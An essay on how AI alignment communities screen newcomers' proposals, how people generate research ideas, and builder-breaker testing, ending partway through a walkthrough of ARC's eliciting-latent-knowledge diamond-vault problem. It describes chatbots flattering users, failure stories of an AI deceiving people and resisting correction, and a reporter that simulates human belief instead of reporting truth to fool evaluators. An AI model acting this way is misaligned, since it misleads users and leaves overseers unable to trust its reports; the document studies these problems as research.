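# How alignment research communities generate, filter and critique newcomers' proposals

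## What newcomers propose, and who decides what gets attention

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want, including systems more capable than the people in charge of them. Much of the difficulty comes from training, because developers can reward only what they can measure, and a system that learns to score well on the measure may do something other than what they intended.

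Some people ask a chatbot whether their idea for solving alignment is any good, and come away believing that they have found a new framework for the field. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, a guide from July 2025, explains that developers train chatbots towards the replies that human raters like. Developers can reward the correct answer when the question is about a sum or a date, but when the question is "is my idea any good?" they reward whatever raters like, and raters often like flattery. One version of ChatGPT was so agreeable that it agreed with a user who said it was too agreeable.

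People outside the field steadily propose ideas to alignment researchers, some with a chatbot's help. A proposal is any stated idea for making AI systems safe, or for research towards that, whether it is a single paragraph or a full research plan. A newcomer is someone without a record of alignment research, which includes most students and many professors of other subjects.

### A solution, a topic or a project

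A solution to the whole problem is a claim that AI would be safe if developers built it in a certain way, such as by training it to care about human flourishing. A research topic is an area where more knowledge would help, such as why chatbots flatter their users. A testable project is small enough for someone to finish and has a result that could contradict what its author expects. For example, a student could ask a model to grade two hundred short arguments of known quality, presenting each once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and measure how much the grades differ.

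Newcomers often present a topic as if it were a solution. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (April 2023), moderators of LessWrong, a discussion site where much alignment work appears, drafted a list of common failures. One was the post that tells developers to make the AI do something that sounds helpful but doesn't describe, even approximately, how to make sure that it does. It is easy to write that an AI should care about human flourishing, but there is no accepted method for training a network to care about it or for checking afterwards that it does. The moderators advised finding one sub-question without a known answer and making progress on that.

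More recently, some newcomers have made the opposite mistake. In *Raemon's Shortform*, the LessWrong moderator Raemon described a run of submissions in about March 2026 from people who had spent months with ChatGPT experimenting on the insides of language models, for instance by switching off part of a network to see what changes. These are projects, and they sound plausible at a glance, but the writers usually don't say why the experiment should interest anyone. The reader gets a result, perhaps a correct one, without a question that it answers.

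Reviewers have to judge these three kinds of proposal differently. For a solution, a reviewer has to look for a case in which it fails. A topic can hardly be wrong, so the reviewer can assess little beyond whether the newcomer is likely to do something useful with it. For a project, the reviewer can ask what each possible result would teach, and whether the newcomer has the skill and computing power to get a result.

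### Where a proposal can go

The most open route is a post on LessWrong. Moderators decide whether a newcomer's first post appears, and readers' votes then largely determine how many people see it.

The Alignment Forum is a site for researchers, linked to LessWrong. Habryka (2018) wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that one of its core goals was to make it easier for new people to start technical alignment research. However, newcomers cannot post there directly. In a Q&A at the launch, LessWrong's team said that the Forum had some 50 to 100 members, mostly from established research organisations, and that they expected this number to grow "rarely and slowly". Everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, where outsiders can comment. Members can promote good LessWrong posts and comments to the Forum, so an unknown author can reach its audience with a member's endorsement.

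The team also asked the people it had invited to the trial version what they wanted to read, and 34 replied. On a five-point scale for how often they wanted to see each kind of post, they gave new theoretical research 4.4 and new machine-learning research 4.2. Good informal discussion of basic questions about advanced AI, where many newcomers begin, got 3.3. The survey is small and old, but it fits the complaint that beginners' questions and researchers' interests compete for space.

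In a prize contest, a sponsor sets the question and judges choose the winners. An early one, the AI Alignment Prize, began in late 2017, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. In a fellowship, newcomers do research for some months, usually under a mentor. Places are limited, and staff and mentors choose among the applicants. A newcomer can also talk to an experienced researcher, who alone decides whether the idea is worth discussing again.

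Newcomers can also submit work to academic journals and conferences, where editors and reviewers judge it. By spring 2026, a journal specifically for alignment was being planned. In *An Alignment Journal*, Riedel and MacKinlay proposed paying reviewers and publishing each accepted paper with a reviewer's short guide to whom the paper is for, what it contributes and where to be careful.

The same experienced researcher may be a Forum member, a contest judge and a mentor, so a newcomer rejected through all three routes may not have received three independent opinions.

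### Why the field filters, and why it is hard

Reading proposals takes time from the few people who could be doing research, and mentors are especially scarce. LessWrong's moderators attach a standard text to some rejections, explaining that AI essays arrive every day and that they lack the time to review them all thoroughly. In July 2025 Raemon estimated that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting accounts of some emergent process they had discovered while talking to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. A colleague's count put the latest monthly average nearer eight a day, up from less than one in the past.

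Filtering has drawbacks whether readers or moderators do it. *LW moderation* (2023), a post by Ruby, another of the site's moderators, compares the two arrangements. If everything goes live and readers vote, no small group controls what appears, but by the time a terrible post has a score of minus 20, it has wasted several people's time. If moderators check first, readers are spared this, but the site depends on moderators who, by Ruby's account, "have only so-so judgment" and will turn away some people worth having.

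Better moderators would help only to a limited extent, because alignment has no agreed test of success. In much of machine learning, a new method can get attention by beating older ones on a standard benchmark. Riedel and MacKinlay described foundational alignment research as often difficult to evaluate and a poor fit for machine-learning conferences, partly because it does not produce benchmark scores.

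Researchers cannot test most of the ideas on the systems they are meant for. Many proposals concern future AI whose work people will be unable to check. Researchers can learn something from experiments on present-day models, but if a method works because a person can still tell good answers from bad, its success is little evidence that it would work when nobody can.

Stock objections can go out of date. In their 2023 list, the moderators countered the proposal to give an AI a helpful-sounding instruction partly by saying that nobody knew how to direct an AI to do anything at all. The moderator who drafted the list added that the researcher Mark Xu partly disagreed and expected existing training methods to produce AIs capable of moderately complicated actions. AI agents now carry out long tasks from plain instructions, so Xu was right about ordinary tasks, and a newcomer who heard only that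 objection in 2023 would have had some reason to feel unfairly treated. It is still unclear whether an agent that follows instructions today would keep following them if nobody could catch it disobeying.

Hurried reviewers rely on surface signs such as clear prose and familiar vocabulary, but LLMs have made those signs much less useful. In a July 2026 policy, the EA Forum, a neighbouring site of the effective altruism movement, described posts that look worth reading but contain no ideas, or only a couple of bullet points' worth. Raemon said the LessWrong team had disagreed about whether a few of the more sophisticated submissions were legitimate.

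### False rejection and false acceptance

A false rejection means turning away a proposal or person that would have proved useful, and a false acceptance means spending attention or money on one that proves useless. Ruby treated moderation as a problem of sorting things into two groups, where a stricter bar produces fewer false acceptances but more false rejections as long as the moderator's discernment stays the same.

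Suppose 100 proposals arrive, and ten would prove useful if somebody took them up. A reviewer with decent but imperfect judgement might do as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Bar | Accepted | Useful and accepted | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 50 | 9 | 41 | 1 |
| Middle | 20 | 7 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Moving from the low bar to the high one screens out 39 more useless proposals, but also five more useful ones. If an expert spends three hours on each accepted proposal, the higher bar saves 117 hours on useless ones, or about 23 hours for every useful proposal lost. That is well worth it if the useful proposals are modest improvements to existing experiments, but a terrible mistake if one of them is the idea the field was missing, and nobody knows how common each kind is.

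The right bar also depends on how many proposals come in, which was Ruby's main argument. With ten times as many proposals of the same quality, the low bar would let through 410 useless ones and the high bar 20. A forum can perhaps absorb 41 useless posts, but 410 would make the others hard to find.

Ruby also worried that people who find the site because AI is in the news may be a worse fit than those who used to find it through neighbouring blogs and research circles. Suppose only two proposals in 100 are useful and the reviewer's judgement is no worse than before. At the low bar, roughly one accepted proposal in 26 would then be useful, down from more than one in six.

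Reviewers learn more from wrongly accepting a proposal than from wrongly rejecting one, because readers complain about bad proposals, while rejected authors usually go away. If a rejected idea was good, it may be years before anyone else has it. Ruby admitted to wrong rejections that other people had caught and assumed there were more that nobody had. LessWrong now keeps rejected posts public, so outsiders willing to read through them can look for such mistakes. A reviewer who learns mainly from complaints will probably become stricter over time.

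### Research taste and anchoring

Better judgment reduces both errors at once, and researchers call the relevant skill research taste. LessWrong's *Research Taste* defines it as "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". A more exact definition is the ability to choose, before the results are in, problems and approaches that turn out to be worth the work. A researcher can have a strong intuition and be wrong, so only a record of choices and outcomes can distinguish taste from confidence. In alignment that record builds up slowly, for the same reasons that make proposals hard to judge, so experienced people are tempted to credit newcomers with taste for sharing their preferences.

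Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first ideas, examples or teachers one encountered, and so to consider too few alternatives. Psychologists use the word for the way a first number pulls later estimates toward it. A student who first read about human raters and flattery may write ten proposals for better rating schemes and never ask whether ratings are the right thing to train on.

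Keeping newcomers from anchoring on existing ideas can conflict with keeping them from repeating old ones. Moderators want newcomers to read the standard arguments first, since otherwise many will post an idea that others have answered dozens of times. A commenter under Ruby's post pointed out that not knowing the standard material is sometimes fine, because it allows a fresh look. Both views are plausible, but newcomers would spend their first month differently depending on which they followed. Mentoring has a similar difficulty, because a student who has learned to choose well and one who has learned to make the mentor's choices will submit much the same plans, at least until they face a problem on which the mentor is wrong.

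### A short timeline

- Before 2009, discussion ran on mailing lists such as SL4 and blogs such as Overcoming Bias. LessWrong dates from about 2009; its moderators gave its age as 14 in April 2023.
- In about 2015 the Agent Foundations Forum opened. The Alignment Forum replaced it, with a trial version on 10 July 2018 and the official launch on 29 October, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*.
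- In the winter of 2021-22 MATS began, a fellowship that matches newcomers with mentors and has since become one of the large ones.
- In April 2023 LessWrong's team announced stricter moderation after an inflow of new users interested in AI. Traffic to the site had doubled in a year.
- On 24 March 2025, a date recorded in *LLM acceptable use policy*, LessWrong adopted its first policy on LLM-written posts, because more and more of them were arriving.
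- In about March 2026 LessWrong extended automatic rejection to established users whose posts score too high on a detector of LLM text. In July the EA Forum chose to require disclosure and leave readers to decide what to read.

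## Having ideas: think first or read first, alone or in a group

Most advice for people new to alignment is about what to read. In the summer of 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth tried to teach about a dozen MATS fellows how to have ideas, and described the exercises in *MATS Models*. The training took three weeks of a three-month programme. Participants told him they got a lot out of doing each workshop even once. Wentworth didn't know how often anyone should repeat the workshops, or whether the skills would last.

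### Wentworth's exercises

For the giant text file, a participant opens a blank document and writes down everything they can think of about one broad topic, including hunches, observations, possible experiments and notes on where ideas came from. Wentworth's topic was what natural selection and gradient descent (the procedure that trains neural networks) tend to produce in complicated environments, especially its internal structure. Participants write fast, and some of the notes can be wrong or impossible for anyone else to follow. They leave out solutions, because Wentworth didn't want them distracted by trying to connect every thought to solving alignment. The file supplies raw material for the other exercises.

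The prototypical-example drill trains people to keep a concrete case in mind while someone talks in abstractions. The participant picks a technical paper from an unfamiliar field and reads the abstract, stopping after each sentence to sketch an example of what it might be about. Guessing is better than looking things up. A partner complains whenever the example is too vague. Then one person explains an abstract argument while the other demands examples. If someone says that an AI may pursue a proxy for what its designers wanted, the partner asks which AI and which proxy, and keeps asking until the answer is something like a robot vacuum cleaner that scores a point for each gram of dust it picks up, and so empties its bin on the floor to clean up the same dust again. According to Wentworth, practically nobody in the partner's role is annoying enough.

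In the framing exercise, participants take a concept such as stable equilibrium and find three examples unlike any they have thought of before. They then use the concept to identify what is interesting about each one. For example, when one of two supermarket queues gets shorter, people move to it and the gap closes. Participants might then ask how big a disturbance the queues could absorb, and what would happen if customers couldn't see the other queue. Wentworth reasons that people who know a mathematical idea usually fail to apply it because they don't notice that a new situation calls for it. Odd examples also force participants to work out which parts of the idea are essential.

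Before running an experiment, participants ask what they would already have seen in everyday life if their claim were true. If that doesn't settle it, they turn to fast experiment design. Wentworth tells them to find a way of looking at the system that would show whether the hypothesis is right, wrong or confused, and might show other things too, rather than aim to answer a question. His reason is that a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and less than half a bit on average if they were already 90% sure of it, while picking one theory out of a thousand equally likely ones takes about ten bits.

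His example is computing the largest singular values of a matrix from a neural network, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input along each of its main directions. If one value is much larger than the rest, the matrix acts almost entirely along a single direction. If not, the values still show how many directions matter, a question the participant may not have thought to ask.

This can lead to the kind of submission Raemon described, which has a result but no question. Participants have to know what a revealing measurement looks like, and Wentworth found that the exercise relied heavily on his feedback to each group.

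### The facilitator, and a conjecture about a party

In the conjecture workshop, two people turn a vague intuition into a mathematical statement. The conjecturer has the intuition, and the facilitator helps put it into words by asking for examples, summarising their understanding so far and restating the main claim. The facilitator doesn't suggest solutions, point out ways the idea could fail or argue about whether it is right.

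Wentworth took the idea from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation. As Wentworth understood it, at most two people can do this kind of work together, and one of them has to be a facilitator. This is because a speaker with a half-formed idea may adopt a listener's clearer one without noticing that the original has gone. Wentworth built this into his teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who facilitates discussions and writes up the results.

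The workshop has five loose steps, which he illustrates with a host planning a party.

1. **Tell a concrete story.** The host wants ten people in one room on one night. If each guest has 20 ways to spend the evening, there are 20 to the power of 10 combinations, or about ten trillion, and the host wants one of them. The facilitator asks for physical examples whenever the story gets abstract.
2. **Make a concrete claim.** The host's actions have to "point in the same direction". If half the invitations give a different time or place, the party fails. The facilitator again asks what each phrase means physically.
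3. **State it generally.** A system that steers part of the world into a small set of outcomes must act consistently. The facilitator makes the conjecturer repeat this slowly, gives each important thing a name and asks what kind of thing it is, such as a number, a set or a function.
4. **Make it formal.** Let X be the state of the world that evening, and let P′ be a probability distribution over the states in which the party succeeds. The expected value of log P′(X) then scores how well an action serves the party. The conjecture is that many of the host's actions must come near the top of the available options on this one score. If a term is still vague, the pair goes back to the story.
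5. **Wiggle.** The conjecturer imagines changing the example wherever the mathematics allows it, and checks that the same changes make sense in the story.

The last step can expose a gap even here. Moving all ten invitations from seven o'clock to eight does no harm, but moving just one does. The formula scores each action separately, but whether the host should write "eight o'clock" to one guest depends on what the host has told the other nine. The conjecturer therefore has to say whether the formula holds those nine invitations fixed. A facilitator would ask about this and let the conjecturer answer.

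If a precise version turned out to be true, it might help researchers recognise that a system is steering towards something before they know what. Most conjectures from a workshop will presumably be false or trivial, but if a false one is precise, someone can at least refute it.

### Alone or in a group

In 1957 Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Psychologists tested this by comparing the ideas of groups with the pooled ideas of the same number of people working alone, with duplicates removed. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, counted 22 such experiments. In 18 of them the people working alone produced more ideas, and the other four, all using two-person groups, found no difference.

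They then ran four experiments of their own to find out why. In the first, 48 German schoolboys spent 15 minutes suggesting ways to improve relations with foreign workers. Groups of four averaged 28 different ideas, while four boys working alone averaged 74.5 between them. Raters judged an average of 2.5 ideas per group to be good, compared with 9.5 for every four boys working alone.

Fear of judgement was one possible explanation for the difference between groups and individuals. In the second experiment, 36 psychology students worked alone, and the experimenters told some of them that judges behind a one-way mirror would rate their ideas or that a psychology class would watch a video of them. These students averaged about 26 ideas per topic, compared with 47 for those who expected no such audience. However, a third experiment, with 64 students, found that this fear explained little of the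 difference.

The fourth experiment tested whether having to wait for a turn was the problem. Sixty students suggested ways to reduce unemployment, some of them in separate rooms with lights that showed when someone else was talking.

| Arrangement | Had to wait for others | Heard others | Ideas per four people |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Together in one room | Yes | Yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms, intercom and lights | Yes | Yes | 38 |
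| Separate rooms, lights only | Yes | No | 46 |
| Separate rooms, told to ignore the lights | No | No | 103 |
| Alone | No | No | 106 |

Waiting roughly halved the number of ideas, even for students who couldn't hear anyone else. Each arrangement had only three sets of four students, so the differences among the top three rows mean little. The gap between those rows and the bottom two is hard to attribute to chance. Diehl and Stroebe recommended that people develop ideas alone and then meet to discuss and evaluate them.

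A later meta-analysis also found that groups produced fewer and worse ideas, with greater losses in larger groups. It attributed the pattern mainly to social pressure, whereas a review by Stroebe and Diehl still attributed it to turn-taking. Working alone removes both, so a newcomer can follow the advice without knowing which explanation is right. The review adds that even the best remedies had only brought group members up to what they would have produced alone, and that people keep believing in group brainstorming because of an illusion that it works. This is a reason to be cautious about the good reports from Wentworth's participants, who had nothing to compare the workshops with.

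Spending fifteen minutes suggesting ways to reduce unemployment is not much like research, because nobody has to learn anything first and no suggestion has to survive a test. *Brainstorming and task performance in groups constrained by evidence*, from 2004, uses a task that is closer to research.

In that experiment, people brainstormed while trying to work out a hidden rule as evidence accumulated from trial to trial. Four people working alone still did better at the brainstorming than four meeting face to face. In two laboratory experiments that the psychologist Schooler co-authored, individuals searched more widely than groups when the problem was badly defined, and about as widely when it was well defined. Much of alignment is badly defined, so these results also favour starting alone.

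None of these experiments tested a facilitator. Most of them counted ideas, and a count wouldn't show whether a listener had replaced a speaker's fragile idea with a different one. Wentworth's arrangement does avoid the turn-taking problem, because only one person in the pair is trying to have ideas.

People also have to choose among the ideas they produce. Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel (2014) report in *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* that participants preferred feasible ideas to original ones. This preference is sensible for a first project, but it could lead a newcomer to discard the most unusual idea in the giant text file.

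### Think first or read first

*7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* (Akash, 2022), co-written with Thomas Larsen, lists as its first trap the belief that you have to be up to date on the literature before contributing ideas. It argues that many people find certain kinds of new idea easier to have before they read, because afterwards it is harder to ignore how others have framed the problem.

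LessWrong's moderators argue for reading first because others have probably already had the newcomer's idea and answered it. Wentworth thought that most newcomers waste years on dead ends or on subproblems of little value. However, much of the burden of reinvention falls on the people who have to answer the newcomer's post. A newcomer who thinks for a weekend, then reads, and only then posts will spare them most of that burden. The newcomer may lose the weekend, but will probably understand the objection better for having wanted the idea to work.

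The two sides also disagree about how much background a newcomer needs. Wentworth estimated that training researchers with skills like his would take about a year, including a lot of technical study. Akash describes spending too much time on fundamental mathematics and computer science as another trap, and gives working through all of Wentworth's study guide as an example. Akash also says that people can get near the frontier of alignment in six months to a year, and a commenter asked how they could do this.

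Neel Nanda, who mentors MATS fellows in mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), recommends learning only the minimum before starting a project. In 2025 he advised spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, and then working in sprints of a week or two. He says beginners needn't worry about having good ideas at this stage, because they can extend a published paper or take an idea from a mentor.

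Nanda argues that beginners should first practise the skills that give quick feedback. Someone who writes a faulty experiment may find out within hours, but it can take months to learn whether a research idea was good. Beginners who follow this advice accept some anchoring in exchange for early practice. The approach suits interpretability, where experiments on small models are cheap and fast. It is less helpful to someone whose idea concerns AI more capable than any that exists, because they may not be able to learn much from any five-day project.

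Reading can also lead newcomers to outdated topics, because the field moves quickly. Nanda often sees them working on topics that were popular a year or two earlier but that experienced researchers have since dropped. The old papers still look exciting, and readers can rarely tell from them that the field has moved on.

Akash lists deference as a related trap. Some newcomers hear that alignment divides into outer alignment (giving the AI the right objective) and inner alignment (making sure it adopts that objective), and start working on one half without noticing that the division is somebody's model of the problem and may be a poor one. Others join a senior researcher's programme without understanding how it would help, so they can't tell which results would matter.

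Newcomers also lose sight of the goal. They start learning machine learning to make AI safer, but some months later they are still studying it without knowing which skills they still need or when to stop. The post suggests asking from time to time how the current work is supposed to help, and trying to solve the whole problem by proposing solutions and looking for ways they fail. The second exercise is close to Wentworth's "game tree".

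The list rests on the two writers' impressions, and they warn that readers can overcorrect for every trap. One commenter wondered whether such advice produces good research or just people who resemble the researchers already thought successful. Another, Geoffrey Miller, pointed out that the list seems to assume readers in their early twenties. A professor who changes fields may be less likely to defer too much than to think that alignment would go faster if everyone understood the professor's subject.

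### What examples do to designers

Engineers have studied a similar choice in the laboratory. In 1991 Jansson and Smith asked student designers for ideas for products such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof coffee cup. Some students also saw a picture of an existing solution with deliberate faults. These students tended to copy its features, including the faults, even when told not to. The samples were small. One experiment had 31 engineering students, 16 of whom saw the example, according to EdrawSoft's *Design fixation*, an anonymous set of study notes. Later researchers found the same effect, called design fixation, among academics who teach engineering design.

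A University of Michigan experiment complicates this evidence for thinking first. Researchers gave about 120 students the coffee cup and bicycle rack problems. Half saw an example, and the other half began with a design of their own. Everyone then brainstormed for 30 minutes. According to the university's *When stuck in a rut, it may be time to try ideas*, the students who had seen no example stuck more closely to their own first idea than the others did to the example.

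Fixation may not explain all of that difference, because two designs by the same person tend to look alike anyway. But a newcomer who avoids reading can still anchor on their own first idea. Holding back solutions, as in the giant text file, might help by delaying the point at which they have a favourite to defend, though Wentworth didn't test this.

Examples can also help. *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design* (Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues, 2011) proposed that some examples restrict people while others stimulate them. *Fixation or inspiration* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined 43 design studies and found that people who saw examples produced ideas in fewer categories, but that the ideas were more novel. These people seem to have explored fewer kinds of idea in more depth. A single uncommon example helped most. A newcomer might therefore gain more from reading one unusual proposal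 closely than from skimming ten popular ones.

Sio and colleagues also found that designs were better the more they copied from the examples. This is unsurprising for products, since the example usually works. Copying is less likely to help in alignment, where no solution is known to work.

Warnings about fixation have had mixed results. Jansson and Smith's instruction to avoid the faults failed, but Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, found that fixation decreased when they taught master's students about it, in a study of only 12 teams. Explaining how fixation works may help more than forbidding a particular feature, but the evidence for that is thin.

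These design tasks are more like research than listing ways to reduce unemployment is, because a design has to meet several requirements at once, but they are still short exercises on objects everyone understands. A student who isn't shown an example coffee cup still knows what coffee is and has read the brief, while a newcomer who has read nothing about alignment may not know what the problem is. For the newcomer, the closest equivalent to seeing no example would be to read careful descriptions of the problem before other people's solutions.

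### Ideas from a language model

Many newcomers now ask an LLM for ideas before they read or think. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People with AI help produced work that was 0.27 standard deviations more creative than the work of people without it, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. Most tasks involved things like stories, products and unusual uses for a brick, although one study had 310 academic participants working on research proposals.

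How much AI narrows the range of people's ideas depends on when they use it. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026), 644 people wrote short metaphors, for instance about the worst film they had ever seen. One group worked alone, another received five AI-written metaphors before starting, and a third wrote their own metaphors and received AI help only with explaining them. Each metaphor was scored on how close it was to the average of the others on the same subject, so higher scores mean more alike. Native English speakers scored 0.42 alone, 0.46 with AI ideas and 0.43 with AI explanations, and non-native speakers scored 0.40, 0.45 and 0.41. The AI made the metaphors more alike when it supplied ideas but hardly at all when it only helped explain them, though the explanations themselves did become more alike.

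Independent raters, who didn't know which metaphors had AI help, gave higher average scores to those written with AI ideas. A newcomer competing for a reviewer's attention may therefore do better by asking the AI first, even if the reviewer then receives many similar proposals. *Timing Matters* (2025), which Dong and Yakura also cite, compared using an LLM before and after people had thought of their own arguments on health topics. More original ideas remained when the LLM came second.

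The writers in the metaphor experiment used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and better models may narrow people's ideas less. When Dong and Yakura had models write the metaphors themselves, Claude Sonnet 4.6's were more varied than those of the weaker GPT-4o mini, but less varied than those of any group of people. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that ideas from the older GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less varied than people's in all five datasets it examined. In *IDEAFix* (2026), better prompts made single ideas more novel, but models from different companies still gave similar answers, so switching between models may not help much.

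*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) sorted research ideas by the kind of gap they addressed and contribution they offered. The LLMs' ideas clustered around combining and synthesising existing work, while human researchers' ideas covered a much wider range. The pattern held across model families and scientific fields. A newcomer who wants a different kind of idea, such as a new way to pose the problem, has more reason to start without an LLM.

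*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) compared research ideas that models generated with and without a set of papers to read. Ideas from the same set were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than ideas generated without papers. But when the researchers pooled ideas from different sets, four of the five methods of choosing papers gave 10.2% to 18.1% more diversity than no papers. People may not respond to reading as these models did. If they do, giving every newcomer the same reading list would narrow the range of ideas in the field, while giving them different lists would widen it.

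## Testing your own proposal by trying to break it

A newcomer can test an idea before anyone else reads it by looking for a case where it fails. In the builder-breaker method, a builder proposes a strategy and a breaker describes a situation where it gives a bad result (a counterexample). The builder then repairs or replaces the strategy, and the breaker tries again. Two people can take the roles, or one person can alternate between them. The method is best known from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation that Paul Christiano led.

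### One failure is enough

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano described his work as alternating between thinking of an algorithm for training a safe AI and thinking of a plausible story in which the algorithm goes badly wrong, so that the AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. He dropped an algorithm as soon as he had one such story, even if the events in it were unlikely.

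Computer scientists often work this way. A claim that a method is fast on every network has to hold for the most awkward network anyone can draw, such as two dense clusters joined by only two links. Christiano acknowledged that nobody can describe a whole future world as completely as a theorist can describe a network. The breaker's story therefore always leaves things out, and somebody has to judge whether the missing parts could be filled in.

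Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Christiano how compelling a story about a proposal's failure had to be before he went back to looking for algorithms. Christiano replied that he had "a pretty low bar", because he treated a story as plausible until someone showed that it wasn't.

Stories sometimes fail. In one, an AI predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom, without using any concept a person would recognise. Christiano noticed that the computer running the simulation is part of the world, so it would have to simulate itself in full detail, which is impossible. He fixed the story by letting the AI take some shortcuts while still thinking in concepts alien to people. He decided that this version could happen and went back to improving the algorithm.

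He looked at worst cases partly for practical reasons. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often quicker than working out how it would usually behave. The players can also use very simple imaginary AIs, since an algorithm that is supposed to work in every case has to work on those too. He also worried that a method might work on AI of about human ability but fail soon afterwards, before anyone had time to replace it.

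Christiano guessed that he had a 25% to 50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only experiments would matter. Even if the theory succeeded, he expected the practical work that followed to be far larger.

### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) played the game at length on one problem. They imagined an AI guarding a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the vault through a camera but doesn't understand the machinery well enough to operate it.

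Part of the AI is a predictor, which takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the video the camera would show next. People rate predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions whose video would get a good rating.

Some of those actions protect the diamond, but others only make the video look good. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a retelling for general readers, describes a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond to the camera lens. Viewers rate the result well, so the AI may learn to help thieves do this. The owner could install more cameras, but a capable enough AI might find a way around all of them, and ARC didn't want owners to be in an arms race with their own security systems.

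The predictor must already contain the missing information in some form. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, its calculation must have taken the photograph into account. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI to report such information, even when people cannot check the answer.

The builder first proposes adding a reporter to the network. The reporter has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "is the diamond in the vault?" Developers train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly about scenes that people can't follow.

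To look for a counterexample, the breaker has to specify how the predictor works. ARC supposed that it uses a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Given the values of some variables, a program can calculate how likely each value of the others is. ARC supposed that people also think with a Bayes net, but with different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person might have just one for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country".

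Training could then produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It finds where the predictor's variables locate the diamond, checks whether that point is inside the vault, and answers accordingly. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

| Scene | Is the diamond in the vault? | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
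|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | No | No | No | Yes |
| Someone tampers clumsily with the camera | No | No | No | Yes |
| Someone tampers in a way no person could notice | No | No | Yes | No |

Developers train a reporter by adding up a penalty, called the loss, for every answer that differs from the label a person gave. If r(x) is the reporter's answer to scene x, y is the person's label and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch, the total is

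L(r) = ℓ(r(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(r(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(r(xₙ), yₙ).

When people label every training scene correctly, both reporters match every label and so have the same loss. Adding a million more scenes of the same kind would not change this. Only the scenes in the last row of the table could separate the reporters, and people would label those incorrectly. If the video misleads people into mislabelling three scenes out of 1,000, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator only 997, so training favours the simulator.

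Nobody could say whether training would produce the human simulator or the direct translator. Under the worst-case standard, that uncertainty was enough for ARC to reject the strategy without claiming that training would produce the simulator.

### Two rounds

Christiano and colleagues set out a round of the game in five steps. The brackets show how each applied to the reporter.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy (train on questions that people can answer).
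2. The breaker proposes a test case (the predictor and the people use different Bayes nets).
3. The builder describes the result they hope for in that case (the direct translator).
4. The breaker describes a bad result that the same training could produce (the human simulator).
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's case is impossible, or that training would avoid the bad result after all.

If the builder's argument succeeds, the breaker has to find another counterexample. If not, the builder needs another strategy.

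A counterexample to ELK has to be clear-cut. The breaker must argue that the AI understands the question, that its answer is definitely wrong, and that it has the information to know better. A diamond that has left the building qualifies, but one balanced on the threshold doesn't. The players can leave many details vague as long as they can supply them on request.

In the next round, the builder looks for labels from someone who knows more than the people watching the video. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels the scene. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9. An observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody has touched the camera. A reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer, and the operator's label shows the error.

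The breaker responds with a better simulator. It still reasons with human concepts, but more thoroughly than any one observer, so it checks all 100 weaknesses and finds number 9. The simulator again matches the operator's labels as well as the translator does. The two differ only once the AI finds an attack that no human operator could have devised, perhaps one that corrupts the computer's memory through a transistor effect unknown to physicists.

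The builder therefore tries to teach people about transistors. AI assistants help them run experiments and learn new science. The people then use what they have learned to stage cleverer attacks for the training data. ARC allowed the builder to assume the assistants were honest, although nobody knows how to guarantee this.

This time the breaker answers that people may need much more computing power than the predictor to acquire the same knowledge. The predictor learned through ordinary training by gradient descent, while people learn through explanations they can follow. For example, a system that predicts how proteins fold may take far less computing power to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. ARC wanted a solution that required only slightly more computing power than training the unsafe AI. Within that limit, the predictor may know things that people and their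 assistants don't, and the bad reporter simulates the best-informed person the limit allows.

The breaker made this counterexample much stronger by assuming that the assistants are honest. It applies to every scheme for improving human judgement with AI help, so the builder can't answer it by designing better assistants.

After a third attempt to improve the data, ARC turned to the reporter's inner workings and looked for a way to penalize the simulator more than the translator.

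| What training penalises | Why this might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
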